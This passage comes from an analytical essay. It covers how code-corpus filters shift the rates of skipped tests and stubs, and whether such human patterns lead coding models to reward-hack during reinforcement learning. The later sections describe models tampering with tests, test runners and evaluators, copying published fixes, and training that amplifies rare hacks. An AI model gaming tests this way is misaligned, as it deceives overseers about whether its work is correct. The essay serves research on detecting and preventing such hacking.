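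Corpus makers usually publish only the overall retention rate, $R = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$, where $p$ is the share of files with the pattern before filtering, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the fractions of files with and without it that the filter keeps. The rate after filtering is $p' = p\,r_1/R$, which is at most $p/R$ because $r_1$ can't exceed 1. A filter that keeps 90% of files can raise a 2% rate to at most 2.2%, while one that keeps 13% could raise it to about 15%. Either filter could also lower the rate to zero, because each removes more than 2% of files.

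### The heuristics in The Stack v3

For the training release of v3, Hugging Face filtered files by line length, share of alphabetic characters and markers of generated code, and put size caps on some languages. The effects on test code described here are expected, not measured.

Tu and colleagues use similar rules in UltraData-Code. For most programming languages, they drop a file if any line is longer than 1,000 characters or the average line is longer than 100. For nearly all files, they also require at least 25% of the characters to be letters.

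| Heuristic | Test code it could remove | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Long lines | Tests that store a whole web page or data record as one string | Fewer strict comparisons, so a slightly higher rate of weak assertions |
| Low alphabetic share | Tests with long tables of numbers | The same |
| Generated-code markers | Empty tests from code generators | Fewer tests with no assertion |
| Size caps | Large test files, if the cap covers their language | Fewer files with at least one skip, since large files contain more tests |

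The third heuristic probably matters most. Programs that generate code for calling a web service often produce a test file too, with one empty test per function for the programmer to complete and a "generated by" line at the top. Tu and colleagues search the first 1,000 characters of many files for such phrases. This removed about 137 million file records, or 1.8% of those that passed the earlier checks. Even if only a few of these records were test files, those few could have contained a large share of all the empty tests.

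Filters based on line length and the share of letters should leave the rate of skipped tests among test files about the same, because a skip mark hardly affects either measure. The rate among all files may rise, because compressed scripts and data files fail these filters more often than tests do. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 files are test files and 50 of those contain a skipped test. If the filters remove 10% of the other files and 2% of the test files, whether or not they contain skips, the rate among test files stays at 5% but the rate among all files rises from 0.50% to 0.54%.

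### OpenCoder's rules on assertions and placeholders

Huang and colleagues built the OpenCoder corpus with more than 130 filtering rules, some of which directly affect tests and stubs. One rule drops a file if more than 40% of its lines contain an `assert` statement. They explain that such files are often tests, with relatively simple and repetitive code. Another rule drops a file if more than 1% of its lines contain a phrase such as "TODO" or "FIXME". They found these phrases repeated so often that a model might produce placeholders instead of working code. This reason for the rule is the imitation hypothesis applied to stubs, but they don't report testing it.

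The 1% threshold is much stricter for short files. One TODO is enough to remove a file of fewer than 100 lines, while a file of 500 lines can have five. The rule would therefore remove a short file containing the stub `return False  # TODO`. The same stub without the comment would pass this rule, although it is harder to recognise and probably worse to learn from.

The TODO rule can also raise the evasive share of skipped tests. Under the codebook, a skip isn't evasive if the file shows a plan to repair the problem, and a TODO comment is often the only sign of one. Suppose there are 100 short test files with one skipped test each. Thirty have a TODO comment explaining when to re-enable the test, and 20 of the other 70 skips are evasive. The rule removes the 30 files with a comment, which raises the evasive share from 20% to 29%.

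Huang and colleagues also drop Python files in which the number of functions is more than 20% of the number of lines, because the functions may be too simple. Python programmers conventionally leave two blank lines between functions. If those lines count, the rules on functions and assertions have an odd combined effect on files that contain nothing but short, identical functions:

| Every function in the file has | Lines per function | Functions per line | Lines with an assertion | Result |
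|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assertion | 4 | 25% | 25% | dropped |
| One assertion and a skip mark | 5 | 20% | 20% | kept |
| Two assertions | 5 | 20% | 40% | kept |
| Three assertions | 6 | 17% | 50% | dropped |
| Only `pass` | 4 | 25% | 0% | dropped |
| A one-line docstring and `pass` | 5 | 20% | 0% | kept |

Adding a skip mark to every one-assertion test would stop the filter from removing the file. Real files also have imports and set-up code, which lower both percentages, so few will be this close to the thresholds. But the example shows how a filter with no rule about skipping can keep skipped tests more often than active ones. The last file in the table might still fail a separate rule that limits how often `pass` occurs.

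### Two rates that move in opposite directions

Suppose the assertion rule removes 300 of the 1,000 test files in the earlier corpus of 10,000, and only three of those 300 contain a skipped test.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Test files with a skipped test | 50 | 47 |
| All test files | 1,000 | 700 |
| All files | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| Rate among test files | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Rate among all files | 0.50% | 0.48% |

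The same filter keeps 94% of files with a skipped test, 70% of all test files and 97% of all files. A rate rises if the filter keeps a larger share of the files with the pattern than of the files in the denominator. The filter therefore raises the rate of skipped tests among test files and lowers the rate among all files. The two rates would move in opposite directions if the filter kept any share of the files with a skipped test between 70% and 97%.

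If a study reports only one of these rates, its choice of rate could determine whether filtering appears to reduce or increase skipped tests. It should report both rates, along with the number of test files before and after filtering.

### Filters that use a trained model

Many newer filters use a model's judgement instead of hand-written rules. A large language model grades a sample of files, and a much smaller model learns to predict those grades and then scores the whole corpus. The large model's instructions contain the grading criteria, so they are the best guide to how the filter might affect tests.

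Stack-Edu is a filtered version of the training data for the StarCoder2 models. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima et al., 2025) describes how a Llama model rated 500,000 pieces of code from 0 to 5 for educational and structural quality. Classifiers for 15 languages were trained to predict these ratings, and the filter used a cut-off score of 3. Filtering reduced about 450 billion tokens to 125 billion, or 28% of the original, so the rate of skipped tests, stubs and weakened assertions per token could have risen by a factor of up to 3.6 if the filter kept every instance. It is hard to guess whether the rate rose or fell, because a well-commented test can show a reader how to use a function, but a file of fifty near-identical assertions has little educational value.

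The appendix to *Seed-Coder* (2025) prints the full prompt behind ByteDance's filter. The ByteDance team had an earlier DeepSeek model grade 222,066 files with it, trained a smaller model on the grades, and dropped the lowest-scoring 10% or so of files. The prompt has no instructions about tests, skip marks or TODO comments, but several of its general criteria could affect them:

| Criterion in the prompt | Code it could count against |
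|---|---|
| Few repeated calls to the same function | Thorough tests that try one function on many inputs |
| Little hard-coded data | Tests with many expected values |
| No massive blocks of commented-out code | Tests that somebody has commented out |
| Complete functionality that isn't overly simple | Stubs |
| A score of zero for little or no effective logic | Files that contain only stubs |

By these criteria, a test that checks twenty inputs could well score lower than one that checks a single input. A skip mark doesn't lower the score. The prompt penalizes stubs more, but the smaller model doesn't apply it perfectly. On 1,178 test files, its scores differed from the larger model's by 0.91 points on average, and the ByteDance team reports that files deserving a zero remain hard to identify, so some files containing only stubs probably survived the filter.

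Since this filter removes about 10% of files, it can raise a rate by a factor of at most 1.11. The earlier steps, which removed duplicates and files with syntax errors, cut the volume of raw data by about 98% and could have changed the rate far more.

ByteDance's training data also include about 100 billion tokens of commits from repositories with at least 100 stars. The model learns to predict each code change from its commit message and some context. If a programmer loosened an assertion under the message "fix failing test", the model would learn to produce that edit in response to that message. A count based on file snapshots would miss these edits.

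UltraData-Code is the only one of these corpora with a separate category for tests. Tu and colleagues had a Gemini model assign each of 50,000 files per language to one of seven roles, then trained a classifier to label every file. The TEST role covers code whose purpose is to verify other code, whether or not the tests run, so a file full of skipped tests still qualifies.

The final selection leaves out files with the EXCLUDE role, which covers generated files, empty files, stub files and files that contain only comments. If a programmer comments out every line of a test file, the file should go into EXCLUDE, but if they skip all its tests with one `pytestmark` line, it should stay in TEST. The role applies to whole files, so a single stub among ten working functions wouldn't exclude the file.

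Files in the other six roles, including TEST, must pass two more filters. One is a quality score based on ByteDance's prompt, and 92.26% of Python files pass it. The other is an algorithmic relevance score, which estimates whether a file contains substantial computation or problem-solving. After all the filters, 12.96% of Python files remain.

Before selection, 52.80% of Python files have the TOOL role (utilities and libraries) and 3.70% have the ALGO role (algorithms). That leaves at most 43.50% for TEST, which shares the remainder with four other roles. TEST's share is probably much smaller, since Rao and colleagues found that 19% of files in fairly popular Python repositories were tests.

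Tu and colleagues found that selecting files with a high relevance score increased the shares of algorithms, data processing and web code, but not of tests. The selection therefore probably removes at least as large a fraction of test files as of other files. Its effect on the rate of skipped tests in the remaining test files is unknown. Tests that contain some computation of their own are more likely to be kept, and these may be the longer, more fragile tests that programmers skip more often. The relevance score also depends on the file's path, so the same test could score differently in `tests/` and in `examples/`.

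Retention rates don't carry over from one corpus to another. When Tu and colleagues applied their selection method to the training release of v3, it kept 25.44% of Python files, almost twice the share it kept from their own corpus. They had recalibrated the relevance threshold, and Hugging Face had already filtered and deduplicated the files differently.

Developers have a strong incentive to filter this heavily. Tu and colleagues found that a small model trained further on the selected Python files solved 43.1% of short programming problems on average, compared with 25.2% for the same model trained on unselected files. When they trained a separate model on each role, ALGO files gave the best results. Benchmarks of this kind score functions written from a description and don't measure how well a model writes tests. The training data of strong coding models may therefore contain a smaller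 share of test code than The Stack.

### When a model rewrites the files

The retention formula assumes that a filter keeps or removes files without changing them. Fujii and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the code, which can remove a pattern from a file or introduce one.

The SwallowCode corpus started with about 41 million Python files from The Stack v2. Removing files that didn't compile under Python 3.10 left about 37 million. Removing files that scored below 7 out of 10 on pylint, a program that checks Python style, left 24.1 million.

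Fujii and colleagues switched off Pylint's default warning about TODO comments, so a comment that could get a short file removed from OpenCoder has little effect here. They left on the warning about unused arguments, so a stub that ignores its input and returns a constant lowers the file's score. They also reduced the score in proportion to the share of the file's tokens that are comments. A file with a score of 8 falls below the cutoff of 7 if comments make up more than an eighth of its tokens. Python counts a whole comment line as one token, so a programmer would have to comment out a lot of code to get a file removed.

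A Llama model then rewrote each remaining file twice, first to improve its style and then to make it self-contained and efficient. The second prompt included an instruction to replace code that was too simple or not self-contained with something "more educational and useful". Many stubs are clearly too simple, so the model probably replaced them with working functions. A test that imports the function it checks from another file isn't self-contained, so the model would have to invent that function or turn the test into something else, and it could easily drop a skip mark while doing so.

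Rewriting could also create stubs. The prompt for the first step includes a template function whose body is a comment, "Your improved code here", followed by `pass`. A model that copied the template literally would produce a stub. In the second step, the model might replace a missing library with a function that returns a constant. Fujii and colleagues checked 100,000 rewritten files for syntax errors and found errors in 0.73% after the first step and 0.46% after the second. Stubs are valid Python, so this check wouldn't detect them.

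Rewriting code can change a function's name without updating the tests that call it. In one study, models trained on restyled code lost about 10 points on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, because they renamed functions to follow Python's conventions and the tests still called the old names. Rewriting a repository one file at a time could cause the same problem if `isLeap` becomes `is_leap` in one file and a test in another file still calls `isLeap`.

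To calculate the rate after rewriting, let $a$ be the share of files with the pattern that still have it afterwards, and $b$ the share of files without it that gain it. If every file remains, the new rate is

$$p' = a\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

Suppose 1% of files contain a stub, and a model rewrites all the files, removing the stubs from 80% of those files but adding one to 0.5% of the others. The new rate is $0.2 \times 1\% + 0.005 \times 99\%$, or about 0.7%, and about 70% of the files with a stub now have one that the model wrote. To measure human habits, a study would have to sample the files before rewriting.

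Tu and colleagues turn algorithm files into programming exercises. For each file, a DeepSeek model writes a task, an analysis, a solution and up to ten test cases. They keep any result that has all four parts, even if its tests are very weak, so the process can add weak assertions to a corpus whose original files contained no tests. However, the main version of their training data leaves out the generated analyses and tests, and it gave better results than the version with all four parts.

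### A before-and-after measurement on The Stack v3

With the full and training releases of v3, a researcher can measure what the filters did to test code. It would be a mistake simply to compare the rates in the two releases, because they also differ in deduplication. An invented example shows how misleading this could be:

| | Test files | With a skipped test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 2,000,000 | 60,000 | 3.0% |
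| One file per near-duplicate cluster | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2.0% |
| Training release, after filtering | 800,000 | 17,600 | 2.2% |

Deduplication lowered the rate from 3.0% to 2.0%. The filters then raised it to 2.2%, because they kept 88% of the test files with a skipped test but only 80% of the others. Comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly suggest that filtering lowered the rate.

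The middle row isn't published as a separate dataset, but the full release has the information needed to reconstruct it:

1. Draw a random sample of clusters, including clusters of one, from the full release and take every file in them. Sampling individual files would not work, because it would leave out some members of a cluster.
2. In each cluster, choose one file by stars, using Hugging Face's tie-breaks for v3.
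3. Look up each chosen file in the training release, by repository and path in case the text has changed. If it is missing, the filters presumably removed it.
4. Check the reconstruction in the other direction. Nearly every file from the sampled clusters that appears in the training release should be one of the chosen files. If a tenth of them are not, the choice of files is wrong and step 3 will blame the filters for it.
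5. Identify the test files among the chosen ones, and label separate samples of those that the filters kept and those that they removed.

The choice in step 2 has to come before the selection of test files in step 5. Otherwise, a cluster whose surviving copy is in an ordinary directory could wrongly contribute another copy from a `tests` directory.

Separate samples in step 5 make the comparison much more precise. If the filters keep a share $R$ of the test files, and the rates among the kept and removed files are $p_{\text{kept}}$ and $p_{\text{removed}}$, the change caused by filtering is

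$$p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{before}} = (1-R)\,(p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{removed}}).$$

In the example, $R$ is 0.8 and the rates are 2.2% among the kept files and 1.2% among the removed ones, so the change is $0.2 \times 1.0$, or 0.2 percentage points. With 5,000 correctly labelled files from each group, the margin of error on this change is about 0.10 points. Two independent samples of 5,000, one from before filtering and one from after, would have a margin of 0.56 points, which is too wide to detect the change. The margin is wider because most of the files are the same before and after filtering, and sampling them separately each time adds noise to the difference.

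The detector also needs separate error rates for the kept and removed files. The removed files will include more generated code and more unusual formatting, and rules that work well on ordinary tests could easily fail on them.

A researcher can use the same sample to find which filter caused the change. Huang and colleagues calculate a score for every rule before removing any files, and tune each rule by examining the files that fail only that rule. A researcher could apply this method to the v3 heuristics and compare the rates of skipped tests among the files that each one removes. Huang and colleagues published the OpenCoder pipeline, so its rules would also be worth running on the same files.

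Tu and colleagues applied a learned filter to the v3 training release and released the files it selected. For Python, it selected 24.7 million of the 97.0 million files that had passed a preliminary cleaning. A researcher could estimate both retention rates without running the classifier by checking which of the sampled test files from the training release appear in this smaller dataset, although the rates would also include the effect of the cleaning.

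## What a frequency in the corpus implies about model behaviour

Suppose a careful study finds that 1% of the test functions in a training corpus are skipped. The argument that this makes a model tamper with tests has four premises:

1. Test-weakening patterns are in the training data.
2. The model learns when they occur.
3. It therefore produces them early in reinforcement learning.
4. The reward then reinforces them.

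A count directly supports only the first premise. The others are claims about training, and any of them could be false even if the count is right.

### Human patterns and model hacks

One objection is that the patterns people write are not the hacks models use. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its models of that name, describes a recurring hack in repository-repair tasks in which the model found the published fix and copied it. A count of skipped tests is irrelevant to that hack, so the argument can explain only hacks that resemble patterns people write.

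Even for those hacks, the count may miss relevant text, because a model can learn about a trick from a description. For example, a manual that explains how to skip a test wouldn't add to the count, because it contains no skipped test. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on synthetic documents about how a test environment works, then on clean instructions. The models then had 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with a grader they could manipulate. All four began to hack, although the prompts didn't mention hacking.

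### The rate in the relevant context

The second premise concerns a particular situation, which is a failing test that someone wants to pass. The overall rate of skipped tests can be very different from the rate in that situation. Writing $C$ for the situation,

$$P(\text{skip}\mid C) = \frac{P(C\mid \text{skip})\,P(\text{skip})}{P(C)}.$$

A corpus might contain 100,000 test functions, of which 1,000 are skipped and 2,000 were failing at some point while a programmer tried to get the suite to pass. If 400 of the skips happened for that reason, the contextual rate is 400 in 2,000, or 20%. If only 10 did, and the rest concern operating systems or missing databases, it is 0.5%. The overall rate is 1% in both cases, so it shows only that the contextual rate can't exceed 1,000 in 2,000, or 50%.

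A model could learn the contextual rate from edits in its training data, such as the pull requests in StarCoder2's data and the commits in Seed-Coder's. A pull request may include the output of the failed test, and an issue discussion may include someone's suggestion to disable the test for now. A snapshot has no history and rarely shows that a test was failing. At best, a comment or the reason given in a skip mark provides a hint.

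A researcher could estimate the contextual rate by sampling pull requests that mention a failing test and calculating the share that skip or loosen the test without repairing the code. The sample has to include pull requests that fixed the problem properly. Even a good estimate would describe how people behave, and a model might not treat its own failing test as the same situation.

How often the model reads such examples also depends on the training schedule. Developers give some sources more weight than others and may repeat the ones they value. If source $j$ supplies a share $s_j$ of the unique tokens, has a rate $p_j$, and is read $e_j$ times, the rate in what the model reads is

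$$\frac{\sum_j s_j e_j p_j}{\sum_j s_j e_j}.$$

Suppose pull requests make up 2% of the unique tokens, and training passes over them five times but over everything else once. They then make up 9.3% of the training tokens. If all the relevant examples are in pull requests, their rate per training token is 4.6 times their rate per unique token.

It is unclear whether the share of such examples matters more than their number. Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Models fine-tuned on a higher share generally hacked sooner. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to the share alone, but because the total was fixed, the number of cheating examples also rose, from 100 to 400.

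In another, more informative result of theirs, Llama 3.2 3B hacked in fewer than 20% of attempts after fine-tuning on about 187 cheating examples among 15,599, but in about 80% after fine-tuning on 200 among 2,000. This suggests that clean examples dilute the effect. If so, the proportion of cheating examples in a corpus is more useful than their number. However, Khalifa and colleagues cite earlier work on deliberately poisoned data in which a fixed number of examples was enough regardless of dataset size.

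### One attempt in a thousand

The third premise doesn't require the habit to be common. If a model games the test in 1 attempt out of 1,000, then 10,000 tasks with 16 attempts each yield about 160 cases that the reward can reinforce. This is a modest amount of training by current standards. Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each in every training step, so at the same rate its model would produce about 160 cases in six or seven steps.

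Even one attempt that games the test can affect training, because GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Suppose 15 attempts fail and the sixteenth passes by gaming the test. The average reward is 1/16, so training reinforces the hack in proportion to 15/16 and discourages each failure in proportion to 1/16. If the sixteenth had failed too, the model would have learned nothing from the comparison. Xiaomi's software discards groups in which every attempt fails. On a task that the model can't solve, a hack may therefore be the only success it learns from.

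However, these 160 cases don't show that the habit came from pretraining, because random exploration could also produce them. Reinforcement learning samples varied attempts, and the model may edit a test in some of them even if it never read an example of a person doing so. If this happens once in 20,000 attempts, the same run yields about eight cases, and the chance of getting none is only 0.03%. If the reward then doubled the odds of the hack every ten steps, starting from a rate 20 times lower would delay the hack's spread by only about 43 steps.

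Exploration also depends on pretraining, which must supply some of the knowledge behind the hack. It is not yet known whether pretraining also makes a model tend to use that knowledge when a test fails.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides evidence that reinforcement learning selects existing behaviour. Zhang trained three small models on short Python problems, once with the usual tests as the reward and once with a much larger set. The usual tests sometimes passed wrong programs, but this was no more common after 400 steps than in the first few, and the models had produced the same wrong outputs before training. However, these were apparently mistakes rather than attempts to exploit the tests. The models had also been instruction-tuned before reinforcement learning, so the mistakes may not have come from the pretraining corpus.

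*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that signs of reasoning about exploits appeared during reinforcement learning, before sustained hacking, and predicted when it would start. This could mean that the reward creates the tendency to hack, but Zhang points out that these signs would also increase if training only selected a tendency the model already had.

The form of a hack may be a better clue to its origin. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. They examined one of the two closely and found that it changed the problem to fit an answer it could compute. A model that was first shown examples of cheating overrode the tests instead. But it also differed in size from the first model, so the examples may not fully explain why the hacks differed.

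Another objection to the third premise is that later training could erase a habit learned in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this for a different behaviour. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. More text about good behaviour reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the effects of pretraining but did not erase them. A habit of skipping tests might persist in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

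To discourage hacking, Xiaomi turned hacks from early experiments into training examples in which the model reconsiders its faulty reasoning and returns to the task. It added these to mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the examples improved the model's alignment but gives no separate figure for their effect. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts in the final run, but this can't be credited to the examples because the team had also removed leaked solutions from the environments, searched for further exploits and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. A 2% rate is also not negligible, since it would mean about 500 hacks in a single training step.

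### What the reward strengthens

The fourth premise seems to conflict with the Qwen Team's figures in *The Verification Horizon*, where tampering with tests goes with a lower pass rate:

| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Pass rate of those attempts | Correlation with passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the test's answers | 3.69% | 47.29% | −0.051 |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% | −0.113 |
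| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −0.112 |
| Fitting the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −0.023 |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −0.036 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +0.010 |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +0.054 |

The average pass rate is 59.99%. The pass rates in the table don't measure how often the behaviour caused the pass, because an attempt that tampers with a test may also contain a correct repair. Multiplying the first two figures for tampering with answers shows that at most 1.7% of all attempts could have passed because of that tampering.

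This invented example shows how a lower pass rate can hide an advantage if the model tampers mainly on hard tasks:

| | Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | All tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tampering | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Without tampering | 891 of 990 (90%) | 182 of 910 (20%) | 1,073 of 1,900 (56%) |

Tampering doubles the pass rate on hard tasks and makes no difference on easy ones, but it appears to lower the pass rate when all tasks are counted together. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would reward tampering on the hard ones. We can't tell from the Qwen Team's published totals whether this happened.

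The same team also found that changing the reward can greatly change a model's behaviour. Without a penalty for suspicious shortcuts, a monitor flagged 37.76% of a Qwen model's attempts on three sets of repository bugs. After training with the penalty, it flagged 1.31%, and the share of attempts that passed without being flagged rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The pretraining data were presumably the same in both cases, so a corpus rate alone can't predict how much a model will hack. However, the same monitor was used to apply the penalty and to measure the results, so both flagged rates exclude hacks it couldn't detect.

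The reward reinforces a hack only if the hack also passes the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* had AI models write wrong patches for 49 repository tasks. One model's wrong patches passed on 22.4% of the tasks, and a stronger model's on 57.8%. These rates measure how often models can pass the tests with wrong patches when they try to, not how often they do so in ordinary training.

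The same audit examined patches that had passed their tests and were used as training data. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of 873 patches used to train one coding agent to be wrong fixes, compared with 5.4% and 2.3% in two other collections. The 873 exclude patches identical to the official fix, so the share of wrong fixes among all passing patches would be slightly lower. Some of the wrong patches contained code that checked for the test's own input, but others were ordinary mistakes. The audit did not test how training on the wrong patches affects a model.

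How far the reward strengthens a hack depends on how often the model can solve the task honestly. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a standard formula for an idealised form of reinforcement learning that limits how far a model moves from its starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability of response $y$ to task $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the limit. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so training can make rare hacks the most common response on tasks the model almost never solves. If a model solves a task honestly in 20% of attempts and hacks in 0.1%, and training eliminates all the failures, hacks make up 0.5% of the remaining responses. On a harder task, with 0.01% honest solutions and the same 0.1% of hacks, they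 make up 91%.

Actual training doesn't follow this formula exactly, because a change made for one task also affects the others. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a grader that accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. The share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, because the grader penalised it on the others. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16.0%. That result varied widely between runs, and at a higher learning rate all ten runs ended well above the starting level.

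This may explain why the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment didn't spread, since each would pass on only one task. Switching off the tests could work on almost every task where the model can edit them, so training is most likely to amplify this kind of hack.

### The matched-corpus experiment

To find out whether human test-weakening code causes the behaviour, researchers would have to train matched models on corpora that differ only in the measured pattern. Improta and colleagues' retraining on cleaned functions came close to this for other faults, but only at the fine-tuning stage. For skipped tests, the experiment could work as follows:

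1. Make several versions of one corpus: the original, one without skip marks, and one with ten times as many. Edit the files instead of deleting them, since deletion would also remove the tests. In another version, replace each skip mark with a harmless one of similar length, such as a label for slow tests, to check that the editing itself has no effect.

2. Make two more versions with equal numbers of added skips. In one, put them in pull requests after a test fails. In the other, put them in unrelated contexts. Comparing the two tests whether the contextual rate matters more than the overall rate. Leave the manuals in every version, so that all the models know what a skip mark does.

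3. Pretrain models from scratch on each version, with the same size, number of tokens and training order. Repeat this with several random starting points, because two models can differ by chance. Give all of them the same instruction tuning, and screen it for cheating examples.

4. Before reinforcement learning, give each model new tasks with failing tests and count how often it weakens a test. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 independent attempts per model. It would be cheaper to measure the probability that the model assigns to a skip mark after a failing test.

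5. Train copies of each model in two environments, one where weakening a test earns the reward and one where it doesn't. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used a patched copy of a hackable coding environment as a control in this way. Use hidden tests to distinguish hacks from correct solutions, and record which hacks each model uses as well as how many.

The fifth step also needs repeated runs. Deng and colleagues ran the same training recipes many times and measured when hacks made up half of the attempts. When they used the median of five runs to predict the median of another five, the average error was 23.5%. With only five runs per corpus, an apparent delay of 20% could easily be due to chance.

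The possible results have different interpretations:

| Before reinforcement learning | After it | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| More skips in the corpus lead to more test weakening | The difference remains or grows | Human examples contribute to the later behaviour |
| More skips in the corpus lead to more test weakening | All models end up hacking equally often | The examples provide a head start, but the reward leads to the same behaviour without them |
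| No difference | A difference appears | The examples left a tendency that the first measurement missed |
| No difference | No difference | The examples have no detectable effect at this scale |

The last result would be hard to interpret if none of the models learned to hack. Some of the smaller models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments resisted hacking even after seeing examples of cheating. The researchers should therefore fine-tune one model on obvious examples of test tampering. If that model doesn't hack either, they can't tell from the experiment whether the corpus matters.
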